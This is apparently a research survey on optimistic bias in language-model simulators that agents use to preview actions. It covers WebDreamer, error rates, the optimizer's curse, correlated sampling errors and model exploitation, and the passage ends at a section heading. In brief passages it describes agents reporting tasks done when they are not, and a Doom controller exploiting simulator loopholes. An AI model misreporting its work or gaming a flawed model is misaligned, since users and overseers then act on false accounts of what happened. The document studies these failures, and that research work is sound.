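# Optimistic hallucination of success when language-model agents simulate their own actions

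## How an agent tries out its actions in simulation before acting

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as typing commands, clicking links or calling software tools, and reading the results. Many agents carry out whatever action the model proposes next. Others first use a model to predict what each of several possible actions would lead to, then pick the one with the most promising prediction. Designers like this method because a mistake in simulation has no real consequences, while a mistake on a live website can place an order or change an account. But the model can predict success for an action that would actually fail, and the agent may then choose that action because of the prediction.

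*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-only household where an agent moves objects by typing commands. The task is to put two soap bottles in a cart, and the agent considers the command "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". A simulator, also called a world model, predicts the result of an action. Here it predicts "You pick up the soapbottle 2 from the garbagecan 1.", but ALFWorld itself returns "Nothing happens."

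Zhang and colleagues had given the simulator five records of earlier actions and their results, including one in which the agent picked up another soap bottle from a shelf and one in which it arrived at the garbage can, where soap bottle 2 was visible. None of the records showed the condition that made this command fail, and the simulator generalized from the earlier pickup, predicting that this command would also succeed.

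A second example comes from ScienceWorld, a text-only school laboratory. To test whether a substance conducts electricity, the agent considers the command "connect green light bulb anode to switch cathode using yellow wire". The simulator predicts that the wire connects the two parts, but the real reply is "No known action matches that input." Three of the five records were refusals, each because the command had not specified points of contact. The two successful commands had named a contact at each end. The new command did too, so it resembled the successes, but it also mentioned a wire, which they had not, and the laboratory did not recognise the phrasing.

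Zhang and colleagues present the two cases as representative failures of their method. They score the simulator by how closely its text matches the real text, so their results do not show what share of its errors were overly optimistic.

### The lookahead loop

Formally, a simulator is a function, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write as ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ) in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*. The model M takes the current state sₜ and a candidate action aₜ, and returns text describing the state after the action. That text may be a web page, terminal output, a tool's reply or a user's answer. Lookahead means running this function on several candidate actions before choosing one.

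*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an influential version for web browsing. At each step, a language model looks at a screenshot of the current page, proposes several candidate actions, then reviews them and drops those unlikely to help. For each remaining action, the simulator briefly describes only what would change on the page, since a web page can run to thousands of words and a click usually alters a small part of it.

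WebDreamer can also simulate further ahead. A model proposes a sensible next action on the predicted page, the simulator describes the effect of that action, and the process repeats for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The resulting chain, in which each prediction is the starting point for the next, is called a rollout.

A language model then grades each simulated path 1 if the task looks complete, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on track, and 0 otherwise. WebDreamer simulates and grades each candidate several times and averages the grades. It executes the first action of the best path, reads the resulting real page, and starts again. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action, the steps run out, or the agent repeats one action more than three times.

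Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room for Tuesday at three o'clock. The simulator runs each of the agent's three candidate actions three times, simulating only one step each time.

| Candidate action | Simulated results | Grades | Average | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Book" beside Room 4 | Confirmation page; confirmation page; booking form | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 | Nothing, because the button is inactive |
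| Open the calendar at Tuesday | List of free rooms, all three times | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | List of free rooms |
| Type "Tuesday" into the search box | Some rooms; some rooms; no matches | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33 | No matches |

The agent clicks "Book", and nothing happens. An accurate simulator would have given that click three zeros, and the agent would have opened the calendar instead. The simulator's forecast for "Book" was a false predicted success, meaning a prediction that an action will work when it actually fails or does nothing. An action that leaves the state unchanged, like this click, is a no-op.

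Such an error has a large effect on the score because of the grading scale. A useful step that does not finish the task can earn at most 0.5, however accurate the prediction, whereas an imagined confirmation page earns 1. In the example, a single imagined confirmation would have been enough to outscore the calendar, since one grade of 1 and two of 0.5 average 0.67. If the simulator inflated every candidate's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Uneven inflation can change the choice, because taking the highest score favours the candidate whose score was inflated most.

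Here the agent wastes one step, because WebDreamer looks at the real page before it plans again. But the simulator may predict a confirmation again on the next round, and the agent may keep clicking the dead button until the repetition rule ends the run. On a live site, the agent may also be unable to undo the mistaken choice.

A model has more chances to be too optimistic when it simulates more steps. Gu and colleagues tried horizons of one, two and three steps on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of real websites, and the advantage over an agent without lookahead shrank at two and three. They attributed the decline mainly to the model imagining next actions that seemed relevant to the task even when the predicted page did not offer them. The simulated paths then became hard to tell apart because they "all appear somewhat correct". In this case the bias makes the grades useless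 for choosing between candidates, rather than promoting one bad candidate. Gu and colleagues used a horizon of one for their main experiments.

Gu and colleagues warn in their grading prompt that predicted changes may not be faithful to the real website, and they ask the grader to treat unreasonable ones as probable failures. This guards against absurd predictions, but it would do little against a false prediction that clicking "Book" leads to a confirmation page, because that outcome seems reasonable. The training data for their own smaller simulator, Dreamer-7B, may also have encouraged optimism. They collected over 3.1 million interactions with web pages and filtered out the failed ones, which left the model few examples of failure to learn from.

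Lookahead can still help. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the simulator, WebDreamer completed 37% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, against 26% for an agent that acted without simulating. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation in a separate test on shopping tasks and let the grader rank the actions alone, most of the gain disappeared. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, where they rebuilt WebDreamer's loop for 360 desktop tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model. Within 15 steps, the agent completed 43.8% of the tasks when its judge ranked actions without simulation and 41.4% when one-step predictions were added. At 50 steps the two versions performed about equally. The studies differ in model, tasks and details of the judge, and it is not clear which difference explains the disagreement.

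Other systems use the same loop but handle the simulated text differently. In *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), a model proposes K actions, a simulator predicts the next state for each, and the first model reads all K action-state pairs and picks one without using numerical grades. Each step takes K + 2 model calls. *Seer* (2026) applies lookahead to research agents. Its simulator predicts tool replies, but only the real replies to the chosen actions enter the agent's history. A false predicted success can therefore mislead one choice, but the agent doesn't treat it as fact in later steps.

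*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes an agent with less protection. It plans a whole sequence of tool calls against simulated replies and revises the sequence until it looks workable before selecting a plan to execute. Each simulated reply becomes part of the basis for the next call.

### What counts as optimistic

A simulator can be wrong without being optimistic. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models that simulate software environments, includes a call that adds three observations to a database. The real software accepts all three. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was too pessimistic and predicted that all three would fail because of invalid latitudes, although all three latitudes, including 38.75, were valid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted three successes but invented the observer IDs and timestamps in the new records, an error that was neither optimistic nor pessimistic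 about success.

A simulator has an optimistic bias when it mistakes failure for success more often than it mistakes success for failure. Many common measures cannot detect this bias because they ignore the direction of errors. For example, *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) uses a "Hallucinated-State Rate", the share of predicted statuses that disagree with the real ones. A simulator that reports ten failed components as working gets the same rate as one that reports ten working components as failed, but only the first would lead an agent to continue with a broken plan.

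The bias takes three forms. The plainest is success predicted for an action that fails, as with the soap bottle.

The simulator may also invent a favourable reply from a tool. The call may be valid even though the content of the reply is wrong. For example, an agent asks for the cheapest flight on Friday, and the simulator returns one that fits the budget when the real service has none. No action has failed yet, but the rest of the plan depends on a flight that does not exist.

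The remaining form is a skipped error state, in which the simulation goes straight from the action to its intended result and leaves out the error message or rejected form that would come between them. The simulation prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) tells the model to check each call before answering and gives sample errors for a malformed call, an unknown tool, a missing recipient and an amount that is not a number. All of these faults can be found by reading the call. Failures that the call does not reveal, such as an expired login on a real service, are harder for a simulator to anticipate.

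*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies a related problem that is easy to confuse with this bias. In what the paper calls false success, an agent finishes acting and reports that the task is done when the state of the system contradicts it. The agent makes this error after acting, when the real result is available to check, whereas it makes a false prediction of success before there is any result.

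The grader can also misread an accurate prediction. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by running every candidate action on a copy of the virtual computer and giving the grader the real screenshots instead of the simulator's predictions. The agents were given written instructions for each task, and the real screenshots brought no significant improvement over the instructions alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted 2,116 of the failed runs by cause, and the most frequent was the agent misjudging whether the task was complete, for example by ending it too early. Because a model did the sorting, the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests that the simulator is not responsible for every overoptimistic choice.

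### Measures of the bias

Two rates measure a simulator's errors on single actions. The rate of false predicted successes, F, is the share of failing actions that the simulator predicts will succeed. The rate of wrongly predicted failures, W, is the share of successful actions that it predicts will fail.

The clearest case for reporting both F and W comes from robotics, where the simulators produce video or numerical estimates of success instead of text. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested simulators on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. On one set of tasks, their model had an F of only 2.5% but a W of 99.4%, because it predicted failure for nearly everything and so rarely called a failure a success.

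On another test set, a comparison model that Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned only on LIBERO's official data predicted success for about 80% of the failing action sequences (F) and failure for 31% of the successful ones (W). The set contained 484 failing and 1,196 successful sequences, so the model produced roughly 385 false successes and 371 false failures. These errors almost cancel, so an average signed error would have been near zero even though the model missed most of the failures.

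The optimism gap applies to whole plans: it is the success rate of plans inside the simulator minus the success rate of the same plans when the agent replays them in the real environment. If a fraction p of the plans really succeeds, and F and W now refer to plans, then

optimism gap = (1 − p) × F − p × W.

Suppose a simulator predicts success for 50% of the plans that would fail (F) and failure for 10% of the plans that would work (W). On hard tasks, where 30% of plans work, it predicts success for 62%, a gap of 32 points. On easy tasks, where 90% work, the same simulator predicts success for 86%, a gap of −4 points. A small or negative gap on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a simulator recognises failure. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports a positive gap in the board game Diplomacy. Plans that an agent made inside a language model looked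 more successful there than when the game's own software replayed them.

Few studies measure this bias by name, and the most direct ones concern robots. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define "Optimism Bias" as F, the rate at which a simulator depicts success when the true outcome is failure. They take a robot motion that succeeds, spoil it (by loosening the grip, for example), and check whether the predicted video still depicts success. They found the bias to be widespread across 12 model configurations, and they suspect the training data, which consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Their method assumes that a spoiled motion fails. Xu and colleagues borrowed the same kinds of alteration, applied them at several strengths, and executed each altered motion to see whether it failed. In the 80% test above, 1,196 of 1,680 altered motions still succeeded.

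For language-model agents, much of the evidence comes from research with other aims, such as building a more accurate simulator, a cheaper training environment or a better planner. The direction of the errors appears in a case study or a breakdown of failures, or sometimes in a measurement of something else. *BAGEN* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can estimate how much of their budget a task will still use. Optimistic misses outnumbered pessimistic ones in all 20 pairings of model and environment. The errors lean in the expected direction, but they concern an agent's forecast of its own budget use, not a simulator's prediction of what an action will do.

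## Theory: why choosing the best-looking simulation selects false successes

An agent that uses lookahead executes the action with the best predicted result. That prediction may be the best because the action is good or because the simulator overestimated its result. Choosing the highest prediction therefore tends to select overestimates as well as good actions, even if the simulator overestimates and underestimates equally often.

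### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They describe an analyst who estimates the value of several investments and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, the estimate for the recommended investment will be too high on average. An executive who follows such recommendations should therefore expect to be disappointed.

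The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Call the estimates V and the true values μ. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and i′ the option that is really best. Since μ(i*) cannot exceed μ(i′), and V(i*) is at least as high as V(i′),

V(i*) − μ(i*) ≥ V(i*) − μ(i′) ≥ V(i′) − μ(i′).

The last term is the estimation error for the truly best option, and it averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The first term, the overestimate for the chosen option, must therefore average zero or more.

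The size of the overestimate depends on how many options there are. If all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate is smaller when the true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are two apart, the overestimate is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time. The original 2006 paper gave overestimates of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested as the true values move apart.

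The same reasoning applies to an agent. Write the predicted value of candidate action i as

Vᵢ = μᵢ + b + εᵢ,

where μᵢ is the action's true value, b is a constant bias that inflates every prediction equally, and εᵢ is random noise. The agent picks the highest V.

Suppose ten candidates have true values and noise that both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and b is zero for now. The predictions then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning action has an average predicted value of 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.18. True value and noise contribute equally to the spread of the predictions, so on average half of this predicted value is noise, and the action's true value is about 1.09.

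In this example, lookahead still helps the agent choose a better action than it would at random, but the agent overestimates that action's value by a factor of two on average. A random action would be worth 0 on average, and one chosen with a perfect simulator would be worth 1.54.

The curse can arise whenever a choice is based on a noisy score, even without a simulator. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same model for a coding agent that repeatedly edits the program around another language model and keeps the version with the best score on a fixed set of tasks. They ran every version instead of simulating it, yet on all five benchmarks the selected version scored lower on new tasks than on the tasks used to select it. The curse would produce this pattern, but it may not be the only cause. On two benchmarks, Chen and colleagues had first removed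 tasks with unstable results from the selection set, which may have made that set easier.

### Which errors change the choice

A constant b does not change which candidate wins. If b is 0.5 in the illustration, the winner looks worth 2.68 instead of 2.18, but it is the same action and is still worth 1.09.

Errors that all candidates share can make up much of a simulator's total error. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied planners for simulated robot and navigation tasks. The planners used simulators that predict a compressed version of the next image. Depending on the model and task, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the errors of the planner's scores came from a constant shared by every candidate in a given state. Further training reduced prediction error by 23% in two of their configurations. In one, where the task was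 to push a block to a target position, it closed half of the gap between the planner's choices and those it would have made with perfect foresight. In the other, where a robot arm moved a cube, the choices did not improve, because the training had mostly removed errors that did not affect the ranking of candidates.

Bias can change the choice when it differs between actions. Suppose the simulator overestimates the value of clicking "Buy" by 1, because purchases in its training data usually ended on a confirmation page, but correctly predicts the value of checking the order history. A purchase worth 0 then gets a score of 1, and the agent chooses it over a check worth 0.8. WebDreamer's grading scale had a similar effect in the room-booking example.

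Even a constant bias does harm when the agent compares a simulated action with an unsimulated one. Options such as asking the user a question, checking a record or stopping often have values that the designer or the model assigned in some other way. Suppose asking the user is worth 1.5. In the illustration, the best simulated action looks worth 2.18 on average but is worth only 1.09, so the agent will usually act instead of asking. This happens even when b is zero, and a positive b makes it worse. At b = 0.5, the best simulated action would on average look better than even a question worth 2.5.

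Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before comparing options. This pulls high estimates down towards what is typical. In the illustration, it means halving every prediction. The winner's 2.18 becomes 1.09, which is correct on average, and the question worth 1.5 is now usually chosen.

Halving every prediction doesn't change the order of the ten simulated actions, but correcting for noise can change it if some predictions are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had a reliable label of 50. The labels on the other nine could be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest was 60. All nine contained 45 coins, so the box with the highest label held fewer than the box with the reliable one. An agent faces a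 similar choice when it compares a familiar command with a button on a website it has never seen. The more uncertain prediction needs the larger correction.

The correction requires knowing how noisy each prediction is and what values are typical, and Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where these distributions would come from. In an environment the agent uses every day, a designer could estimate them from past predictions and their real results, but there may be no such record for an unfamiliar website.

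### Predictions of plain success or failure

Often the simulator predicts only success or failure, without a numerical score. Suppose an agent considers 100 actions, 30 of which would work, and executes one at random from those the simulator predicts will succeed.

| Simulator | Working actions approved (of 30) | Failing actions approved (of 70) | Approved actions that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 90% of working and 40% of failing actions | 27 | 28 | 49% |
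| Approves 100% of working and 40% of failing actions | 30 | 28 | 52% |
| Approves 90% of working and 5% of failing actions | 27 | 3.5 | 89% |

The simulator in the top row raises the chance of success from 30% to 49%, but about half of the actions it approves still fail. Teaching it to reject most failures adds forty percentage points, because most candidates are failures, while teaching it to recognise every working action adds only three.

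Harder tasks make this worse. If only 10 of the 100 actions would work, the same 40% approval rate for failing actions means that just 20% of approved actions work. If the approval rate for failing actions were 5%, 67% of approved actions would work.

The problem is also worse for plans with several steps. If a plan needs three steps in a row, and each approved step works independently with the probability in the table, the plan works 12% of the time with the simulator in the top row and about 69% of the time with the one in the bottom row. In both cases, every step succeeds in the simulation the agent sees.

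False approvals also keep an agent from recognizing when it should give up or ask for help. Suppose all ten of its candidate actions would fail. If the errors are independent, a simulator that approves 40% of failing actions will approve at least one of the ten 99% of the time, and the agent will go ahead. If the simulator approves only 5% of failing actions, the agent will still go ahead 40% of the time. Considering more candidates makes a false approval more likely in both cases.

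### Why more samples from the same model help little

Averaging several simulations of each candidate, as WebDreamer does, reduces the error that varies between samples but not the error that the model repeats every time.

Let s² be the variance of the error in a single sample, r the correlation between the errors of two samples for the same candidate, and m the number of samples. The sum of the m errors has m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by m² gives

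variance of the mean = s²[r + (1 − r)/m].

If r is 0.8 and the agent draws ten samples, the bracket equals 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, so 82% of the variance remains. With unlimited samples, 80% would remain. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) expresses the same relation as an effective number of samples, m/[1 + (m − 1)r]. In this example, the ten samples are equivalent to about 1.22 independent ones.

In the illustration with ten candidates, simulating each one ten times, with errors correlated at r = 0.8, would raise the true value of the chosen action only from 1.09 to 1.14, and its estimated value would still be 2.08. If the errors were independent, the same 100 simulations would raise the true value to 1.47.

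Measurements of r for language models come mostly from tasks other than simulation, and some are very high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports results for Fermi estimation, which means giving rough answers to numerical questions. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.10 independent ones. For two different models, the correlation was 0.591. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged the same items repeatedly. Going from ten judgments to twenty raised the effective number of independent judgments from 1.116 to 1.123 for the model with the most correlated errors, and from 1.809 to 1.894 for the model with the least.

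Varying the prompt may not solve the problem either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a failed attempt to make several answers to competition mathematics problems less alike by assigning each a different reasoning strategy. Different models can also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

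In a test closer to simulation, Lu and colleagues scored candidates with the average of three versions of a simulator, trained from different random seeds, and compared this with searching three times as many candidates using a single version. On the block-pushing task, the average of three succeeded 90.8% of the time and the wider search 89.3%. Searching more candidates with one simulator gave more chances to find its errors, whereas averaging partly cancelled out errors that differed between versions. Over nine planned comparisons, in which the agent also marked down candidates that the three versions scored differently, the average gain over a single version was only half a percentage point. Versions trained by the same recipe still shared at least 72% of the error that affected the choice.

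Economists also correct the estimate of a winner by cross-fitting, in which they pick the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that this works best when the options are similar. For a simulator, the second part would be more samples from the same model, which would correct for lucky draws but repeat any error the model makes every time.

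The errors may be even more alike when one model both proposes and simulates actions. For example, a model might propose clicking "Book" because it assumes that the room is free. Its simulation is likely to start from the same assumption and so produce a confirmation page. A confidence gate, which lets the agent follow a prediction only when the model's confidence is high, has the same weakness if that confidence rests on the same assumption.

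This also means that the rate of false predicted successes, F, can be higher in use than in a test. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are 100 actions that would all fail. The model correctly predicts that 60 of them will fail and never proposes them. It wrongly predicts success for the other 40, both when it proposes them and when it simulates them. F is 40% over all 100 actions but 100% over the actions the agent considers. A test on actions chosen by other people or programs could therefore give a much lower F than the simulator has inside its own agent.

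### Planners that exploit their models

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, met this problem long before language-model agents. Many of their systems learn a model of the environment, then use it to choose actions or to train a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. When the policy does well by taking advantage of errors in the model, researchers call this model exploitation.

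In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from shooting, or that made fireballs disappear as they formed. On average, it survived 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, where a controller that moved at random survived 210.

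Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the imitation more random. At a higher noise setting, the controller survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game, so the optimism gap became negative. The extra noise made the imitation harder than the real game and its loopholes less reliable. At the highest noise setting, however, the real score fell to 753.

The Doom controller was optimized at length and could read the simulator's internal state. A language-model agent with lookahead lacks these advantages and usually compares only a handful of actions. Lu and colleagues estimate that with L almost equally good candidates and noise with standard deviation σ, the expected optimism grows like σ√(2 log L). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 would multiply it by only about 1.7. An agent that keeps revising a plan until the simulation succeeds, as MCP-Cosmos does, is closer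 to the Doom controller, because each revision responds to the simulator's last prediction.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues examined whether a good enough simulator would avoid the problem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). They call a simulator exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. They prove that if the agent can choose among all policies, any simulator that does not order them exactly as the real environment does will reverse at least one pair, except in the degenerate case where all policies are worth the same. A simulator that treats some unequal policies as equal must therefore also reverse some other pair.

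The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but it does not show that the agent will find it or that it will matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also ask how far ahead an agent can plan without a reversal larger than some tolerance ε. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong outcomes of any action. The safe horizon is then

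H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1, a simulator with δ = 0.01 is safe for a horizon of 11 steps, and one with δ = 0.1 for about 4. If the simulator always predicts a single outcome that is impossible, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 2 steps. The soap-bottle error, a predicted pickup where nothing happened, would be such a case if the simulator always made that prediction. The formula describes the worst case, so an agent may well plan further without trouble, but it gives a reason to simulate few steps.

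The usual defence in reinforcement learning is pessimism. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, considered agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything out while they learn. Their method replaces the reward r of each simulated step with

r − λu,

where u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that one action has a predicted value of 2 and an estimated error of 1.5, and another has a predicted value of 1.4 and an estimated error of 0.2. With λ = 1, they score 0.5 and 1.2, and the agent prefers the action that it can predict better.

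Yu and colleagues prove that, on average, the penalised score never exceeds the real one if u is at least as large as the model's true error and λ is large enough. In practice they had to estimate u from the variance the learned model predicts. A common alternative is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. A related method, MOReL, ends the simulated run when uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO's softer penalty allows a few uncertain steps if the agent then returns to familiar states.

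This defence is hard to transfer to language models because their errors are correlated. If u is the disagreement between ten samples from one model, and all ten wrongly predict a confirmation page, then u is zero and there is no penalty. Lu and colleagues penalised disagreement between three separately trained simulators, with mixed results. On fixed sets of candidates, the penalty reduced the median gain, but when the agent replanned repeatedly on the block-pushing task, it raised success from 90.8% to 92.0%.

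An agent that pessimistically avoids whatever it cannot predict will also avoid some actions that would have worked, and it will learn less about its environment. Some reinforcement-learning methods instead reward uncertain actions so that the agent explores. That is reasonable in a game the agent can restart, but less so on a live website.

### What could make the simulator optimistic

The optimizer's curse explains why chosen predictions are too high even when the simulator has no bias. The simulator may also be biased, for several possible reasons. These would produce different patterns of error, so experiments can tell them apart.

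| Candidate cause | Pattern of errors it predicts | Change that should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Training text contains too many successes | False successes even for randomly chosen actions, mostly where people seldom write down failures | Training on records with a realistic share of failures |
| Hidden state | False successes for failures that the simulator's input does not reveal | Adding the missing fact to the input |
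| Goal or self-reference in the prompt | A higher predicted chance of success for the same action when the prompt states the goal or attributes the action to the model | Leaving out the goal and describing the action neutrally |
| Post-training | More false successes after post-training than before it, in the same model | Rewarding correct predictions of failure during post-training |
| Selection | Little bias for random actions, overestimates for chosen ones, and more of them with more candidates | Comparing fewer candidates, or discounting the winner's score |

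Tutorials and manuals mostly show commands that work, so a model trained on them may treat success as the normal result of any action. If so, the bias should vary with the training data. Error messages are common in programming forums, so a model might be less optimistic about terminal commands than about online shops. The bias should also reverse when successes are rare in the data. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, observed such a reversal in a small neural network that simulated a grid world, where an agent has to fetch a key before it can open a door. They trained the network on 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. The network then predicted that pickups would fail, so the planner found no way to reach the goal and the agent never succeeded. The network was not a language model, but the result supports the idea that a simulator tends to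 predict whatever its training data contained most often.

Hidden state means facts that affect the result but are missing from the simulator's input, such as an expired login or a sold-out product. The simulator has to make an assumption about these facts, usually that things are in order. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) found that planners acting on such assumptions needed far fewer API calls (requests to another piece of software) than more cautious planners when they could draw on common sense or other prior knowledge. Without it, they saved few calls and failed more often. Hidden state can also produce pessimism if the typical assumption is that the action will fail.

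The wording of the prompt may matter because a language model continues text. A prompt that opens with "the task is to book a room" and then lists a click on "Book" resembles the beginning of a story in which somebody books a room. Telling the model that it chose the action itself could also make it tend to defend the choice. An experimenter could test either idea by changing only the wording, with the action and environment fixed, and comparing both F and W, the rate of wrongly predicted failures. If F fell and W rose by a similar amount, the new wording would only have made the model more likely to predict failure, not better at telling failures from successes.

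Post-training adjusts a model after it has learned to predict text, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. If people prefer answers in which things go well, the model may learn to simulate good results. The best test compares the same model's simulations of the same actions before and after post-training. Comparing two unrelated models would give weak evidence, because they also differ in size and training text.

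Selection can produce false successes on its own or amplify the other causes. For example, if hidden state inflates the predictions for only some actions, the agent will choose those actions more often than their real value justifies. Testing only the actions an agent chose therefore cannot show whether its simulator is biased in general. Testing the simulator on randomly chosen actions removes the effect of selection, and testing it again on the agent's choices shows how much selection adds to the bias. Another check is to vary the number of candidate actions. In the Diplomacy study, the predicted gain rose with that number.

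## One-step tests: predicted outcomes against recorded outcomes

A one-step test gives a simulator a recorded state and the action taken from it, then compares the predicted outcome with the recorded one. Each prediction starts from a real state, so earlier mistakes cannot build up. The simulator also did not choose the actions, so the optimizer's curse cannot inflate the results. If it still mistakes failures for successes more often than the reverse, the bias comes from the simulator itself.

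To find an optimistic bias, researchers have to separate the actions that worked from those that failed, then measure how often the model predicted success for the failed actions and failure for the ones that worked. Many tests report a single accuracy figure instead.

### Why overall accuracy hides the bias

Suppose one simulator predicts success for every action, and another misjudges 20% of the actions that work and 20% of those that fail.

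| Simulator | F | W | Accuracy if 90% of actions work | Accuracy if 50% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts success | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Misjudges 20% of each kind | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

When 90% of the recorded actions work, the first simulator is the more accurate of the two, but it is useless for lookahead because it predicts success for every action.

An average can hide rare outcomes in the same way. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model on 168 transitions (steps from one state to the next) in a text game about growing plants and animals. In 120 of them the player moved onto an object, and in only three did a large animal grow. A simulator that predicted the moves perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 71%. Levy and colleagues avoided this by reporting six types of transition separately. But none of the six is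 a failed action, so their results cannot show whether the model predicts success too often.

Textual similarity scores can also mislead because, as *Beyond State Consistency* points out, an agent may make different decisions after reading the predicted and real text even when the two overlap heavily. For example, a "Payment declined" page may differ from a "Payment accepted" page by only one word.

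*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that average prediction accuracy is a good guide to how well an agent acts. The study compared agents trained to predict the true next observation with agents trained to predict a mismatched one. In ALFWorld, a text-only household environment, the mismatched training lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8% but first-attempt task success by only 2.75%. Across three settings, accuracy fell by between 15.3% and 61.6%, while success rates never differed by more than 3%. The agents learned from prediction during training but did not use it to look ahead, so the result is more relevant to accuracy as a training target than to simulating actions before choosing one.

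### The tests of 2024

Two early studies tested whether language models could predict the results of actions. For *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), Chae, Kim and colleagues recorded people carrying out 100 tasks on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. They showed four models the current page and the person's action, and asked them to pick the next page from two options. The wrong option was a similar page from the same visit. The models averaged 54.75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

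In a second test, the models had to pick the correct action from ten. GPT-4o did so 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw the real page each action led to. This improvement gave researchers a reason to build better simulators. But the next-page test covered only correct actions, so it could not measure F.

*R-WoM* (2025) repeated the next-page test with steps from both successful and failed attempts at a task, and its models scored above 75%. The steps came from a different source, so part of the improvement may be due to the data. A step from a failed attempt is also not necessarily a failed action, because an agent may click the wrong link and the link may still work.

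*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 2,954 transitions from 31 text games. When something in the game changed, GPT-4 predicted the transition correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It did better on the direct effects of an action (up to 77.1%) than on what the environment then did by itself, such as a cup filling under a running tap (up to 49.7%).

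Wang and colleagues also separated actions that changed something from actions that changed nothing. Given rules written by a person and asked for only the direct changes, GPT-4 correctly predicted the results of 90.2% of the actions that changed nothing and 68.4% of those that changed something. It therefore predicted a false change for no more than about 10% of the actions that changed nothing. The gap partly reflects difficulty, since the prediction of a real change has to match in every detail. The data also leave out the failures that matter most to an agent, rejected commands like the one for the soap bottle, because Wang and colleagues collected only actions that the games accepted as valid.

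Developers have since trained simulators on far more real interaction. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) used more than 10 million recorded runs in seven domains, including terminals, phones and websites. Some came from public logs, which the team valued for unusual cases such as rare API errors. In one published example, an agent runs a Python script and the simulator predicts the full out-of-memory error message. To get this right, the simulator had to work out how much memory the script's arrays would need.

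### EnvSimBench: seven models on successful and failing calls

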